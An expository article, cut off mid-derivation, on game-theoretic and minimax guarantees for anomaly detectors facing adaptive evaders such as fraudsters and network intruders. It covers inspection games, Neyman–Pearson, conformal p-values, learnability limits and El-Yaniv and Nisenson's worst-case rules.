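# Anomaly detection against opponents who adapt: minimax and game-theoretic guarantees

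## Anomaly detectors, evaders and the basic terms of game theory

Anomaly detection is the automatic search for observations that depart from a normal pattern. Banks run it on card payments and logins, network operators on traffic, and factories on machine readings. The usual argument for a detector is that it will catch a certain share of anomalies if they come from a certain distribution. But a bank's fraudsters can study which transactions get through and send more like them, and then the distribution no longer matches the one assumed. Researchers who want guarantees against such opponents have turned to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what somebody else decides.

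### How a detector works

A designer starts with a sample of normal data, meaning inputs the detector should let through, drawn from a distribution P. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as a point in a region where P has low probability density. The designer therefore needs a score for each input that is high where normal data are rare. Some methods estimate the density directly, and others measure the distance to the nearest normal examples. Others compress the input, reconstruct it, and use the reconstruction error as the score. The detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold.

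This works only if most normal data sit in a small region of the space of possible inputs, which Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption. The standard bell curve, for example, extends to infinity in both directions, but about 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96. A detector that uses distance from zero as the score and 1.96 as the threshold flags about 5% of normal data. This share is the false-alarm rate, and δ is the highest rate the operator will accept. In practice nobody knows P, so the designer scores the normal sample and sets the threshold so that at most a fraction δ of the scores exceed it.

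The opposite error is a miss. Suppose the anomalies follow a bell curve of the same width centred on 4. A threshold of 1.96 then flags about 98% of anomalies (the detection rate) and misses 2%. An operator who finds 5% false alarms too many can raise the threshold to 2.58, which cuts false alarms to 1% but increases misses to about 8%. Changing the threshold without changing the score can't reduce both error rates. Ruff and colleagues suggest accepting more false alarms in medical diagnosis and fraud detection, where a miss does more harm, and fewer in monitoring tasks that produce a lot of data. On a network with a million events a day, even a 1% false alarm rate means 10,000 alarms for someone to check.

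Normal data are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate, but the miss rates of 2% and 8% depend on an assumption about where the anomalies lie.

Signature matching, the older approach in network security, compares each input with a list of known attack patterns, so it cannot recognise attacks that are not on the list. Two-class classification learns a boundary between normal and harmful inputs from labelled examples of both. It is the better method if the harmful examples represent future ones. Ruff and colleagues argue that they rarely do, because anything that is not normal counts as an anomaly, and that even with some labels the task is still to outline the normal region. Anomaly detection still relies on some assumptions about anomalies. Several standard methods, including the one-class support vector machine (which fits a boundary around the normal data), implicitly treat anomalies as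 spread evenly over the input space.

### Accidents and opponents

An assumption of this kind may be quite reasonable for a worn bearing. Engineers can record how the vibrations of failed bearings drifted from the normal pattern, and the next bearing will wear in much the same way wherever the operator has set the threshold. But an intruder who disguises an attack as ordinary traffic has looked for inputs that the threshold lets pass.

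Q is the distribution of harmful inputs, and the rejection rule r(x) is the probability that the detector flags input x. For the bearing, Q does not depend on r. The intruder, often called an evader, chooses Q from an attack set, which contains every distribution the intruder can produce, and the best choice depends on r. A rule is deterministic if r(x) is always 0 or 1 and randomised otherwise. The game below shows why a randomised rule can be useful.

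An opponent can attack a detector during training or after it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines an evasion attack as one in which the attacker alters the inputs to a trained model. In image recognition, these altered inputs are called adversarial examples. In a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data used to train the detector. A detector that retrains on live data is open to both. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) describes poisoning experiments on a detector of unusual traffic in a backbone network. The attacker saw the traffic at only one point of entry and added enough during training to raise average link traffic by 10%. The share of later attacks that went undetected rose from 3.67% to 28%. Training data can also be contaminated without an opponent, for instance when a machine was already failing while engineers collected its "normal"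 readings.

How well an evader can choose depends on what the evader knows. NIST calls an attack black-box when the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works. Such an attacker may still be able to submit inputs and see either the system's scores or only its final verdicts. Verdicts alone give the attacker less information, but NIST reports that recent techniques can succeed with them, typically using fewer than 1,000 queries. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and model design. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which features the detector measures but not its fitted parameters.

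Huang and colleagues would assume that the opponent knows the learning algorithm. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that security should not rest on unrealistic hopes of secrecy. They think it more reasonable to count on keeping some of the data private, and they warn that assuming an all-knowing opponent can make an analysis too pessimistic. Still, a guarantee proved against a white-box evader also holds against one who knows less and has the same attacks available, while a guarantee proved against the less informed evader may not hold against the white-box one.

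When both sides keep adapting, they are in an arms race, which here means a sequence of mutual best responses, with each side adopting whatever works best against the other's latest move. Email spam is a familiar example. Filters learned which words were typical of spam. Huang and colleagues describe how spammers responded by disguising the telltale content or adding content that did not look like spam. Filters were then retrained on the new messages. By 2004, researchers had shown that simple spam filters could be evaded, and Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues had modeled the contest as a formal game.

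### One inspection, two days

A very small game can show whether such a race ever settles down. Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler studied inspection games in the 1960s as a model of cheating on arms-control treaties. In *On the Inspection Game*, Ferguson and Melolidakis retell the problem with two players, a customs inspector and a smuggler. The inspector has fewer inspections than there are days, and the smuggler, who sees each inspection as it happens, may attempt one illegal run. Each player receives a payoff at the end. The inspector's is 1 for catching the smuggler, 0 if the run succeeds, and some amount in between if the smuggler never tries. The smuggler loses whatever the inspector wins, so the game is zero-sum.

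Take two days, one inspection, and a payoff of 1/2 for no attempt. Each player has two strategies on day one, and the inspector's payoffs are these:

| | Smuggler runs on day one | Smuggler waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects on day one | 1 | 0 |
| Inspector saves the inspection | 0 | 1/2 |

The right-hand column already includes day two. If the inspector has used up the inspection, a smuggler who waited can run freely, and the payoff is 0. If the inspector has saved it, he is certain to inspect on day two, so the smuggler stays at home and the payoff is 1/2.

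If the inspector inspects on day one, the smuggler should wait. If the smuggler waits, the inspector should save the inspection. But then the smuggler should run on day one, so the inspector should inspect on day one after all. No pair of fixed choices is stable, and an inspector whose fixed plan leaks out gets 0 whichever plan it is. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, finds this circular pattern of preferences in a much larger family of inspection games.

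Both players can instead use a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each choice. Suppose the inspector inspects on day one with probability 1/3. If the smuggler runs on day one, the inspector expects 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0 = 1/3. If the smuggler waits, the inspector expects 1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The smuggler therefore cannot push the result below 1/3. The smuggler can likewise run on day one with probability 1/3, and then the inspector expects 1/3 from inspecting on day one and 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 from holding back.

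The 1/3 comes from making the smuggler indifferent between running and waiting. Let B and A be the inspector's payoffs for inspecting when the smuggler runs and when he waits, and let D and C be the payoffs for not inspecting in the same two cases. Von Stengel gives the inspection probability as (C − D)/(B − A + C − D) and the expected payoff as (BC − AD)/(B − A + C − D). With B = 1, C = 1/2 and A = D = 0, both equal 1/3. The formulas apply only when the players' preferences are circular; otherwise at least one player has a fixed choice that is as good as any mixture.

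This pair of mixed strategies is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player gains by changing strategy while the other keeps to theirs. Allowing the players to randomise therefore gives the game an equilibrium, which it lacks when they are limited to fixed choices and each keeps switching in response to the other.

### The minimax theorem

If both players must use fixed choices, the inspector can guarantee at most 0, and the smuggler can hold the inspector to 1/2 by waiting, but no lower. Where the outcome falls between 0 and 1/2 depends on who guesses better. With mixed strategies, the inspector can guarantee 1/3 and the smuggler can hold the inspector to 1/3, so randomising closes the gap.

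John von Neumann proved in 1928 that it closes in every zero-sum game with finitely many choices. Let M be the table of payoffs to the player who wants a high number, s that player's mixed strategy and t the opponent's. Then

$$\max_{s}\,\min_{t}\; s^{\top} M\, t \;=\; \min_{t}\,\max_{s}\; s^{\top} M\, t .$$

On the left side, the maximising player commits to a mixture first, and the opponent then chooses the reply that minimises the payoff. On the right side, the opponent commits first. The left side is at most the right in any game. Under the theorem the two sides are equal, and their common value is called the value of the game.

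For a detector, the table becomes very large. One player chooses among all the rejection rules with a false-alarm rate of at most δ, a limit that corresponds to the limited stock of inspections. The other chooses among all the distributions Q in the attack set, and the payoff is the detection rate. A minimax rule has the highest possible worst-case detection rate over the attack set. Both sets of choices are usually infinite, and some infinite games have no value. Later versions of the theorem cover infinite sets under certain conditions. Roughly, each player's set must be closed under mixing and include its limits, and small changes in strategy must not cause abrupt changes in the payoff. Anyone who applies the theorem to detection has to check these conditions.

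*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) covers problems in which the inspector examines reported data that the other side can manipulate to conceal illegal actions. One example is material accountancy, which checks stock records for losses.

### Moving first

The players in the table choose at the same time. In practice, an operator often deploys a detector first, and the evader can then take time to probe it. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees the commitment and responds.

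In a zero-sum game with a value, the leader loses nothing by going first if it can commit to a mixture. The inspector can publicly announce its probability of one third and still expect a payoff of 1/3. But if the smuggler learns how the coin fell before deciding, the guarantee drops back to 0. A randomised detector has the same weakness if the evader can predict its random draws.

When the game is not zero-sum, a player can gain by leading. *Recursive Inspection Games* follows Maschler in assuming that an inspector would rather see no violation than catch one, since a violation means that the inspection regime has failed to deter. In the example, suppose a catch is worth only 1/4 to the inspector and the smuggler's losses are unchanged. In simultaneous play, the inspector still inspects on day one with probability 1/3, but the smuggler now runs on day one with probability 2/3, which leaves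 the inspector with an expected 1/6. If the inspector instead commits to the 1/3 in advance, the smuggler waits on day one and the inspector expects 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, twice as much. The smuggler loses 1/3 on average in both cases.

At a probability of exactly 1/3, the smuggler is indifferent between running and waiting. *Recursive Inspection Games* justifies assuming that the smuggler waits by noting that the inspector could raise the probability slightly, which would make waiting strictly better for the smuggler with almost no loss to the inspector. The inspector's advantage depends on the smuggler believing the announcement, so von Stengel has the inspector use a roulette wheel or similar device whose probabilities the smuggler can verify.

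## Why guarantees for a fixed distribution of anomalies fail against an opponent who adapts

An operator who deploys a detector moves first, as in a Stackelberg game, and the opponent can then respond. The usual argument for anomaly detection ignores this response by assuming that anomalies come from a distribution Q that stays the same whichever rule the designer picks. The designer uses a sample of normal data to hold the false-alarm rate at δ, and places the permitted false alarms where normal data are rare, since anomalies are assumed to fall mostly there. These premises yield a detection rate, and sometimes a proof that no other rule has a higher one. This is a fixed-distribution guarantee, which holds only while Q does not react to the detector.

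El-Yaniv and Nisenson (2010), in *On the Foundations of Adversarial Single-Class Classification*, observe that most researchers adopt the low-density rule without arguing for it and focus on the statistical problem of meeting a given false-alarm rate with a finite sample. They remove that problem by supposing that the designer knows P exactly, and find that the designer still has to decide what to flag.

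### Why flag what is rare

Suppose a system produces only four kinds of event, and normal use produces them with probabilities P = (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.80). The operator accepts a false-alarm rate of δ = 0.10. If anomalies follow a distribution Q, flagging one kind of event adds its probability under P to the false-alarm rate and its probability under Q to the detection rate. El-Yaniv and Nisenson compare the operator to an investor with a budget of δ, who buys assets at prices given by P and later sells them at prices given by Q. An investor who knows the selling prices buys the assets with the highest ratio of Q to P until the money runs out.

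Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved the general version in 1933. Let P and Q be known, with densities p and q. No rule with a false-alarm rate of at most δ detects more anomalies than the rule that flags inputs in descending order of q(x)/p(x) until its false-alarm rate reaches δ. Any rule that skips inputs with a high ratio and flags inputs with a lower one could detect more anomalies at the same false-alarm rate by swapping some of the lower-ratio inputs for higher-ratio ones.

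If the anomalies are uniform, each of the four events has probability 0.25 under Q:

| Event | Normal data, P | Uniform anomalies, Q | Q/P | Best rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | Flag |
| Second | 0.05 | 0.25 | 5 | Flag |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.25 | 2.5 | Accept |
| Fourth | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.31 | Accept |

Flagging the two rarest events uses up the 10% budget and catches 50% of the anomalies. Using the budget on the third event instead would catch 25%. Using it on the fourth would allow flagging one occurrence in eight, which would catch about 3%.

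With a uniform Q, the ratio depends only on p, so the best rule flags every input whose density under P is below some threshold. The region it accepts is called a density level set. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) extends this to anomalies that are not uniform. It uses a reference distribution µ to make precise the common statement that anomalies are "not concentrated". Let h(x) be the density of normal data relative to µ; an input x is anomalous if h(x) is at most a threshold ρ. Suppose a share 1/(1+ρ) of inputs is normal and the rest come from µ. The chance that x is normal is then h(x)/(h(x)+ρ), which exceeds one half exactly where h(x) > ρ. Thresholding the density is therefore the same as classifying with the fewest errors, provided the anomalies come from µ.

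This result lets a designer draw artificial anomalies from µ, train an ordinary two-class classifier to separate them from the normal sample, and compare detectors by their errors on test data. It also makes explicit the assumption, stressed by Steinwart and colleagues, that µ and ρ together model the anomalies. Methods that treat anomalies as evenly spread, such as nearest-neighbour density estimates, take µ to be uniform.

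### What the normal sample guarantees

The promise about false alarms needs no model of anomalies at all. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that can wrap around almost any score. The designer splits the normal sample in two, trains the score on one part, and computes the scores of the n points in the other part. If high scores mean unusual inputs, the conformal p-value of a new input x is

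$$u(x) = \frac{1 + \text{number of held-out points scoring at least } s(x)}{n+1},$$

and the detector flags x when u(x) ≤ δ. If x is normal, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking, so it lands in the top fraction δ with probability at most δ. With 999 held-out points and a limit of 1%, the detector flags an input if no more than nine of those points score as high.

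This holds for any P and any score, good or bad, as long as the held-out points and the new normal inputs come from the same distribution. But the 1% is an average over all the held-out samples the designer might have drawn, and a bank has only one. With 999 points, about 7% of samples produce a detector whose true false-alarm rate is above 1.5%. Bates and colleagues construct a stricter p-value that, for a chosen share of samples, say 95%, keeps the false-alarm rate within the limit at every threshold at once, though it sometimes detects fewer anomalies.

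This guarantee covers only normal inputs, so an evader who alters only harmful inputs can't break it. For the same reason, it doesn't ensure that the detector catches anomalies. Random scores also give valid p-values, but a detector that uses them flags anomalies and normal inputs at the same rate, δ.

Even a sensible score may detect very little. In experiments without an evader, *Beyond Validity* (2026) applies three standard scores to eight datasets, in batches of 100 inputs that include five anomalies. It uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of normal inputs among those flagged, here to 10%. With 100 held-out points, the median detection rate was between 0 and 0.4%, depending on the score. Part of the reason is that no p-value can then fall below 1/101, or about 0.0099, and the procedure needs p-values of 0.005 or less to flag just the five anomalies.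 With 250 points such p-values are possible, but the median rates only rose to between 1% and 3%. With 2,000 points they were between 6.5% and 13%. Results varied widely between datasets, with all three scores catching over 93% of the anomalies in one and under 3% in another.

### Rarity depends on the encoding

The claim that anomalies lie where normal data are rare needs a definition of "rare". For a continuous measurement, density is probability per unit of length or volume, so it depends on how the measurement is encoded. If a reversible function f re-encodes a single number x with density p(x), the new density at f(x) is p(x)/|f′(x)|, which is lower where f stretches the scale and higher where f compresses it.

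Changing how the data are encoded can make a density threshold useless. If normal data follow the standard bell curve, with thresholds at −1.96 and 1.96, the density at 3 is 90 times lower than at 0. Replacing every value by its percentile loses no information, since anyone can convert back. But the percentiles of normal data spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1 everywhere in that range and a density threshold can no longer separate anything.

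*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) shows that a similar construction works in any number of dimensions, under mild conditions. It also proves that for almost any positive score chosen in advance, there is an encoding in which the density equals that score. In two or more dimensions, some encodings swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier without changing the overall distribution. So knowing P perfectly, even in a familiar form, is not enough to determine which points are outliers.

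This matters even when nobody tampers with the encoding. Le Lan and Dinh construct an image of nearly black pixels in which about one pixel in a thousand is white. A viewer would pick out the white pixels. But the black pixels are spread over a volume of colour values a thousand times larger, so black and white have the same density, and a perfect density model flags only pixels of a particular dark grey.

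Le Lan and Dinh argue that with unlimited data, the encoding should not affect which points are flagged as anomalies. Storing a payment's amount as a logarithm, for example, doesn't change whether the payment is fraudulent. Scoring by a ratio of two densities meets this requirement because a change of encoding multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point. The designer then has to supply the second density, which is an explicit guess about where anomalies fall. In the work of Steinwart and colleagues, µ serves this purpose. A designer who thresholds the data's density alone is implicitly guessing that anomalies are uniform in whatever encoding the data arrived in.

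Discrete events have probabilities instead of densities, and renaming the events doesn't change their probabilities. But someone still has to decide what counts as one event in the log. If they split the fourth event in the four-event example into sixteen subtypes with probability 0.05 each, every subtype would be as rare as the two events that the operator flags.

Researchers dispute how much of this explains failures in practice. Density models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles were found to assign higher density to pictures of house numbers. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute this to poor estimation. They argue that the distribution of animal and vehicle photographs would never produce a house number, so a perfect model would give it zero density. Le Lan and Dinh are sceptical,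 since even slight noise in the images makes the density positive everywhere. Poor estimation still seems the simpler explanation for the house numbers. But an evader can choose inputs that normal users also produce, and a better estimate of P does not help detect those.

### No detector works for every distribution

Zhang and colleagues also prove that no detector can be guaranteed to beat chance without limits on Q. A detector gives each input a score, and different inputs can have the same score. Someone can therefore construct a Q that differs from P but produces the same distribution of scores, and against that Q the detection rate equals the false-alarm rate. In the four-event example, a score based on P is the same for the first and second events. If Q = (0.10, 0, 0.10, 0.80), the rule that catches half of uniform anomalies catches 10% of anomalies drawn from Q.

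More normal data would not solve this. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied the limits of learning from normal data. Out-of-distribution detection is the usual name for the task when the detector protects a classifier. They fix a class of rules and a family of pairs (P, Q), where P is the distribution of normal data and Q that of anomalies. Detection is learnable if some algorithm, trained only on normal data, approaches the lowest error any rule in the class can reach as the sample grows, at a single rate that holds for every pair in the family. If the family contains all pairs, detection is not learnable for any class whose rules differ at all in what they flag.

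When P and Q overlap, a learner trained without anomalies cannot achieve the lowest possible error for every proportion of anomalies in the test data. It has no information about that proportion, so it must use the same rule for all of them. As the proportion rises from 0 to 1, the rule's total error changes linearly from its false-alarm rate to its miss rate. The lowest possible error is zero at both ends, because accepting everything is perfect at 0 and flagging everything is perfect at 1. A rule that matched it at both ends would have zero error at every proportion in between, which is impossible when P and Q overlap.

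Ruling out overlap does not always make detection learnable. Fang and colleagues show this for classes of rules with a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. A finite VC dimension makes learning possible in ordinary classification, but detection over all non-overlapping pairs remains unlearnable if there is no limit on how many points a rule in the class may accept and if, for every point, at least one rule flags it. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove similar results for AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random anomaly above a random normal input. AUROC involves no threshold, so choosing a better threshold would not solve the problem. They conclude that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere, though detection is learnable in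 some narrower families, for example when anomalous images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style.

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a stronger negative result, but also give conditions under which detection can be learned. Without further assumptions, no learner can handle every non-overlapping pair of P and Q, even if it can use any rule and as much data as each P requires. But if every anomaly lies more than a known distance τ from every normal input, the learner can accept inputs within τ of some training example and flag the rest. This rule never misses an anomaly, and its false-alarm rate shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. If P and Q do not overlap, sufficiently smooth densities can replace the assumption of a gap between normal inputs and anomalies.

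The gap would also protect against an opponent who had to stay on the far side of it, because the rule catches every anomaly there, even if the opponent has studied the detector. But we have no reason to assume that an opponent must stay there. If an intruder can send the same traffic as a legitimate user, no gap separates the two. Garov and Chaudhuri think practical detectors may do well because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties of this kind, and because their samples are closer to the average case than to the worst. Data from a determined opponent are likely to lack these properties and to be further from the average case.

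### An evader who knows the rule

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* (2004) that essentially all data-mining algorithms assume that the data miner's actions don't affect the process that generates the data. This assumption is false in spam filtering, fraud detection and intrusion detection.

In the four-event example, the operator flags the first two events and expects to catch half of all anomalies. An evader who knows this sends only the fourth event, so Q = (0, 0, 0, 1), and the detection rate drops from 50% to zero. The false-alarm rate is still exactly 10%, and the operator sees nothing unusual in the normal data. By Neyman and Pearson's result, the rule is still the best one against uniform anomalies, but the evader's anomalies are not uniform.

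The evader hardly needs to see the rule to avoid detection. El-Yaniv and Nisenson describe an intruder who watches legitimate users of an authentication system for a while and then copies the behaviour that gets them in. The fourth event makes up 80% of normal use, so no deterministic rule with δ = 0.10 can flag it, and anyone who has watched the system can work that out. Such an intruder may choose common behaviour even more often than the users do.

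Against an imitator whose distribution is known, the low-density rule can flag the wrong event. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give an example with two events, where normal data follow P = (0.2, 0.8), attacks follow Q = (0.1, 0.9), and the false-alarm rate is limited to δ = 0.10. Under this limit, the low-density rule flags half the occurrences of the rare event and catches 5% of attacks. The best rule never flags the rare event, flags one in eight occurrences of the common one, and catches 11.25% of attacks. But this rate is guaranteed only while attacks follow Q. An attacker who discovers the rule can send only the rare event and never be detected.

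If the attack set contains every distribution, no deterministic rule can guarantee any detection. A false-alarm limit of δ < 1 forces the rule to accept some observations, and the evader can send one of those. Randomising raises the guaranteed detection rate to δ, which El-Yaniv and Nisenson consider practically worthless. A useful guarantee therefore requires limits on what the evader can do.

Real evaders are usually limited in what they can do. A thief may be unable to steal anything by doing only what customers do most often. If every harmful action in the example required the first or second event, the operator's rule would catch all of them, and knowing the rule would not help the evader. The failure therefore depends on whether the rule accepts some input that is useful to the opponent. A sample of normal data can show which inputs are common, but not which of them can do harm.

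### Faults, drift and adaptation

Many anomalies, however, are not caused deliberately. Steinwart and colleagues list uses for their method that include detecting network intrusions, jet-engine vibrations, abnormalities in medical data and unexpected conditions in engineering. For all of these except intrusions, the independence assumption is as reasonable as it was for the worn bearing.

In these cases, preparing for an opponent would be a mistake. Flagging each of the four events with probability 0.10 guarantees 10% detection however the anomalies are chosen, but it catches only 10% of uniform anomalies, while the low-density rule catches 50%. An operator who expects only faults would be giving up four-fifths of the detections to guard against an opponent they don't expect. The low-density rule will still miss a new kind of fault that happens to look like normal operation, but there is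 no reason to expect that each time.

Distributions can also change without an opponent. Customers buy different things in December, which shifts P and can push the false-alarm rate above its limit until the bank recalibrates. As a fleet of engines ages, the mix of faults changes, which shifts Q. Machine-learning researchers call this distribution shift, or concept drift when it happens gradually. Dalvi and colleagues distinguish it from the problem of an opponent because methods for concept drift let the data change over time but do not let the change depend on the classifier. One way to tell the two apart is to ask whether a different detection rule would have changed the anomalies. An ageing engine would develop the same faults under either rule.

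The size of a change in Q matters less than its direction. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes, so a rule's detection rate can change by at most that distance when Q changes. Suppose the anomalies in the example start out uniform and Q then moves by a distance of 0.10. Detection falls from 50% to 40% if Q becomes (0.20, 0.20, 0.30, 0.30), rises to 60% if it becomes (0.30, 0.30, 0.20, 0.20), and stays at 50% if probability only moves between the third and fourth events. Drift could produce any of these changes, but an evader who can move Q by the same distance always picks the first because it lowers detection the most.

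Retraining can also work against faults but fail against an evader. If the operator collects recent faults faster than the mix of faults changes, the new rule will suit the faults that come next. Suppose instead that an evader can do harm with any event except the fourth. While the operator flags the first two events, the evader uses the third. The operator retrains on these attacks and flags the third event. This uses the entire false-alarm budget, so the operator can no longer flag the first two events, and the evader switches to one of them. The operator's estimate of Q was accurate when retraining began but became wrong because the evader responded to the new rule.

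## Detection as a zero-sum game: the best worst-case rule

An operator who assumes from the start that the evader will learn the detection rule can choose the minimax rule, which has the best worst case, instead of retraining each time the attack changes. El-Yaniv and Nisenson worked out such rules for anomaly detection. The strength of a rule's guarantee depends almost entirely on what the evader can send.

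### The game

The detector knows P, a distribution over a finite list of events, and picks a rejection rule r with a false-alarm rate of at most δ. The evader, who knows P, δ and r, picks Q from the attack set $\mathcal{Q}$. The payoff to the detector is the detection rate, so the best guarantee is

$$\max_{r:\ \sum_i p_i r_i \le \delta}\ \ \min_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \ \sum_i q_i r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is the probability of flagging event i. The evader knows these probabilities but can't predict the random draws. Only passing or being flagged counts, which makes the game zero-sum; evaders with costs and aims of their own need a different model. The share of attacks among incoming inputs doesn't matter either. Whatever it is, the detector should spend the whole false-alarm budget and catch as much as possible with it.

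The minimax theorem applies here because the average of two permitted rules is also permitted and the payoff is linear in both r and Q. The attack set need not be closed under mixing, but an evader can choose at random among its members, and the detection rate is then the rate against their average distribution.

### An evader with no limits

Suppose first that the evader can produce any distribution. The value of the game is then δ, as the previous section stated. To prove this, let $r_{\min}$ be the smallest rejection probability in the rule. The false-alarm rate is an average of the $r_i$ and cannot exceed δ, so $r_{\min}$ is at most δ. An evader that sends only an event with this probability is detected at rate $r_{\min}$, so no rule can guarantee a detection rate above δ. A rule that flags every event with probability δ achieves this bound. Events that normal use never produces are an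 exception, because the detector can always flag them without raising the false-alarm rate. A deterministic rule has $r_{\min} = 0$, so its guaranteed detection rate is 0.

Keeping r secret would not help, because an evader who has never seen it can still copy normal behaviour by setting Q = P. Any rule that uses its full budget then flags exactly a share δ of the attacks. El-Yaniv and Nisenson conclude that only limiting the evader's choices, not the evader's knowledge, can raise the best guarantee.

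### When flagging the rarest events is the best deterministic rule

The low-density rule is optimal against uniform anomalies, but another deterministic rule can do better when the evader chooses from a different set of distributions. El-Yaniv and Nisenson give an example with P = (0.06, 0.09, 0.85) and a budget of δ = 0.10, so the detector can flag the first event or the second, but not both. If the evader's only option is Q = (0.01, 0.02, 0.97), flagging the first event, as the low-density rule does, catches 1% of attacks, while flagging the second catches 2%. Flagging the second event is better whenever every Q available to the evader gives it more probability than the first, by some fixed margin.

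They then prove that the low-density rule is the best deterministic rule if the attack set meets two conditions. Roughly, if the evader can attack a common event more heavily than a rare one, it must also be able to attack with the emphasis reversed. If two events are equally common under P, the evader must be able to swap the probabilities its attack assigns to them.

The proof swaps the decisions on one pair of events at a time. If a rule flags a common event and accepts a rarer one, swapping the two decisions lowers the false-alarm rate. If the best attack against the new rule gives the rarer event at least as much probability as the common one, the new rule catches at least as much of that attack as the old rule did. Otherwise, the first condition guarantees that there is a mirrored attack against which the old rule did no better than the new rule does against its best attack. The swap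 therefore never makes the worst case worse. Repeating it leads to a rule that flags the rarest events first, and the second condition ensures that tie-breaking makes no difference.

For continuous measurements, El-Yaniv and Nisenson prove a similar theorem and give an algorithm that approaches the low-density rule as the sample grows. Like the method of Steinwart and colleagues, the algorithm trains a two-class classifier on normal data and artificial anomalies. But it divides the space into small cells, spreads the anomalies evenly over the cells that contain normal examples, and flags everything outside those cells. The resulting rule is deterministic, and they leave randomised rules for continuous data as an open problem.

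Even the best deterministic rule may have a worst-case guarantee of zero. For example, the set of all distributions meets both conditions, so the low-density rule is optimal there, but its guarantee is zero, like that of every other deterministic rule.

### Keeping the evader at a distance

A detector can only separate two distributions that differ, so El-Yaniv and Nisenson require the evader's distribution to lie some way from normal data. They measure the distance by the KL divergence, here in bits:

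$$D(Q\|P) = \sum_i q_i \log_2 \frac{q_i}{p_i} .$$

The divergence D(Q||P) is zero when Q = P and grows as Q concentrates on events that normal data rarely produce. If the attacker always sends event i, the divergence is $\log_2(1/p_i)$. In the four-event example from the previous section, with P = (0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.80), this is 4.32 bits for either of the first two events, 3.32 for the third and 0.32 for the fourth. The attack set contains every Q with D(Q||P) ≥ Λ, for some fixed Λ.

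The order of the two distributions matters because an evader can make D(P||Q) arbitrarily large by giving almost no probability under Q to some event that normal users produce. For example, the evader could satisfy any lower limit on D(P||Q) by sending the fourth event nearly all the time and giving the first a small enough probability. A limit on D(Q||P) rules this out, because D(Q||P) measures how unusual the evader's own inputs are under P.

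If Λ is so small that the evader is allowed to send nothing but the most common event, the limit has no effect and the value is still δ. With a larger Λ, the evader must also send some rarer events, which the detector can catch.

### Two events are enough

Once r is fixed, the evader wants the distribution Q with the lowest detection rate among those at least Λ from P. El-Yaniv and Nisenson use Lagrange multipliers to prove that an optimal Q needs at most two events, but there is a shorter argument. Suppose Q gives positive probability to three events. The evader can vary these probabilities along a line while keeping their total and the detection rate fixed. The divergence is convex in Q, meaning that it curves upwards along any line, so it keeps rising in at least one of the two directions. The evader can move that way until one event's probability reaches zero. The new Q uses two events,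 has the same detection rate, and is still at least Λ from P. If Q starts with more than three events, the evader repeats the step.

Of the two events, one is normally rare enough to satisfy the limit by itself, with a probability under P below $2^{-\Lambda}$, and the other is more common than that. The common event is there to lower the detection rate, and the rare one to keep Q at the required distance. For a rare event i and a common event j, the evader uses the smallest share q of the rare event that the limit allows, which solves

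$$q \log_2 \frac{q}{p_i} + (1-q) \log_2 \frac{1-q}{p_j} = \Lambda .$$

This turns a search over infinitely many attacks into a short list. The detector then has to choose the $r_i$ so that the lowest detection rate on the list, z, is as high as possible. With the events ordered from rarest to most common, El-Yaniv and Nisenson, in *Optimal Single-Class Classification Strategies*, the 2006 version of their work, state this as a linear program:

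$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximise } z \quad \text{subject to}\quad & \textstyle\sum_i p_i r_i = \delta, \qquad 1 \ge r_1 \ge r_2 \ge \dots \ge r_N \ge 0, \\ & q_{ij}\, r_i + (1-q_{ij})\, r_j \ge z \ \text{ for each rare } i \text{ and common } j . \end{aligned}$$

Standard software solves such problems quickly. Events with equal probability get the same $r_i$, so if P contains K different probabilities, there are at most about K²/4 attacks to check. El-Yaniv and Nisenson looked for an explicit formula for z and did not find one.

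### The four-event example solved

Let δ = 0.10 and Λ = 2 bits. The threshold is $2^{-2}$ = 0.25, so the first three events are rare and the fourth is common.

An evader who combines the third and fourth events must send the third 80% of the time, since 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.8) = 2.4 − 0.4 = 2. If the first or second event replaces the third, its required share is about 65%, because an event that is rarer under P adds more distance.

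Every deterministic rule has a worst-case detection rate of 0%. If the detector flags the first two events, the evader combines the third and the fourth. If the detector uses its budget on the third, the evader combines the first and the fourth. The only other rules the budget allows flag less, so the evader can avoid them in the same way.

A randomised rule has to satisfy

$$0.10\, r_1 + 0.10\, r_3 + 0.80\, r_4 = 0.10, \qquad z \le 0.65\, r_1 + 0.35\, r_4, \qquad z \le 0.80\, r_3 + 0.20\, r_4,$$

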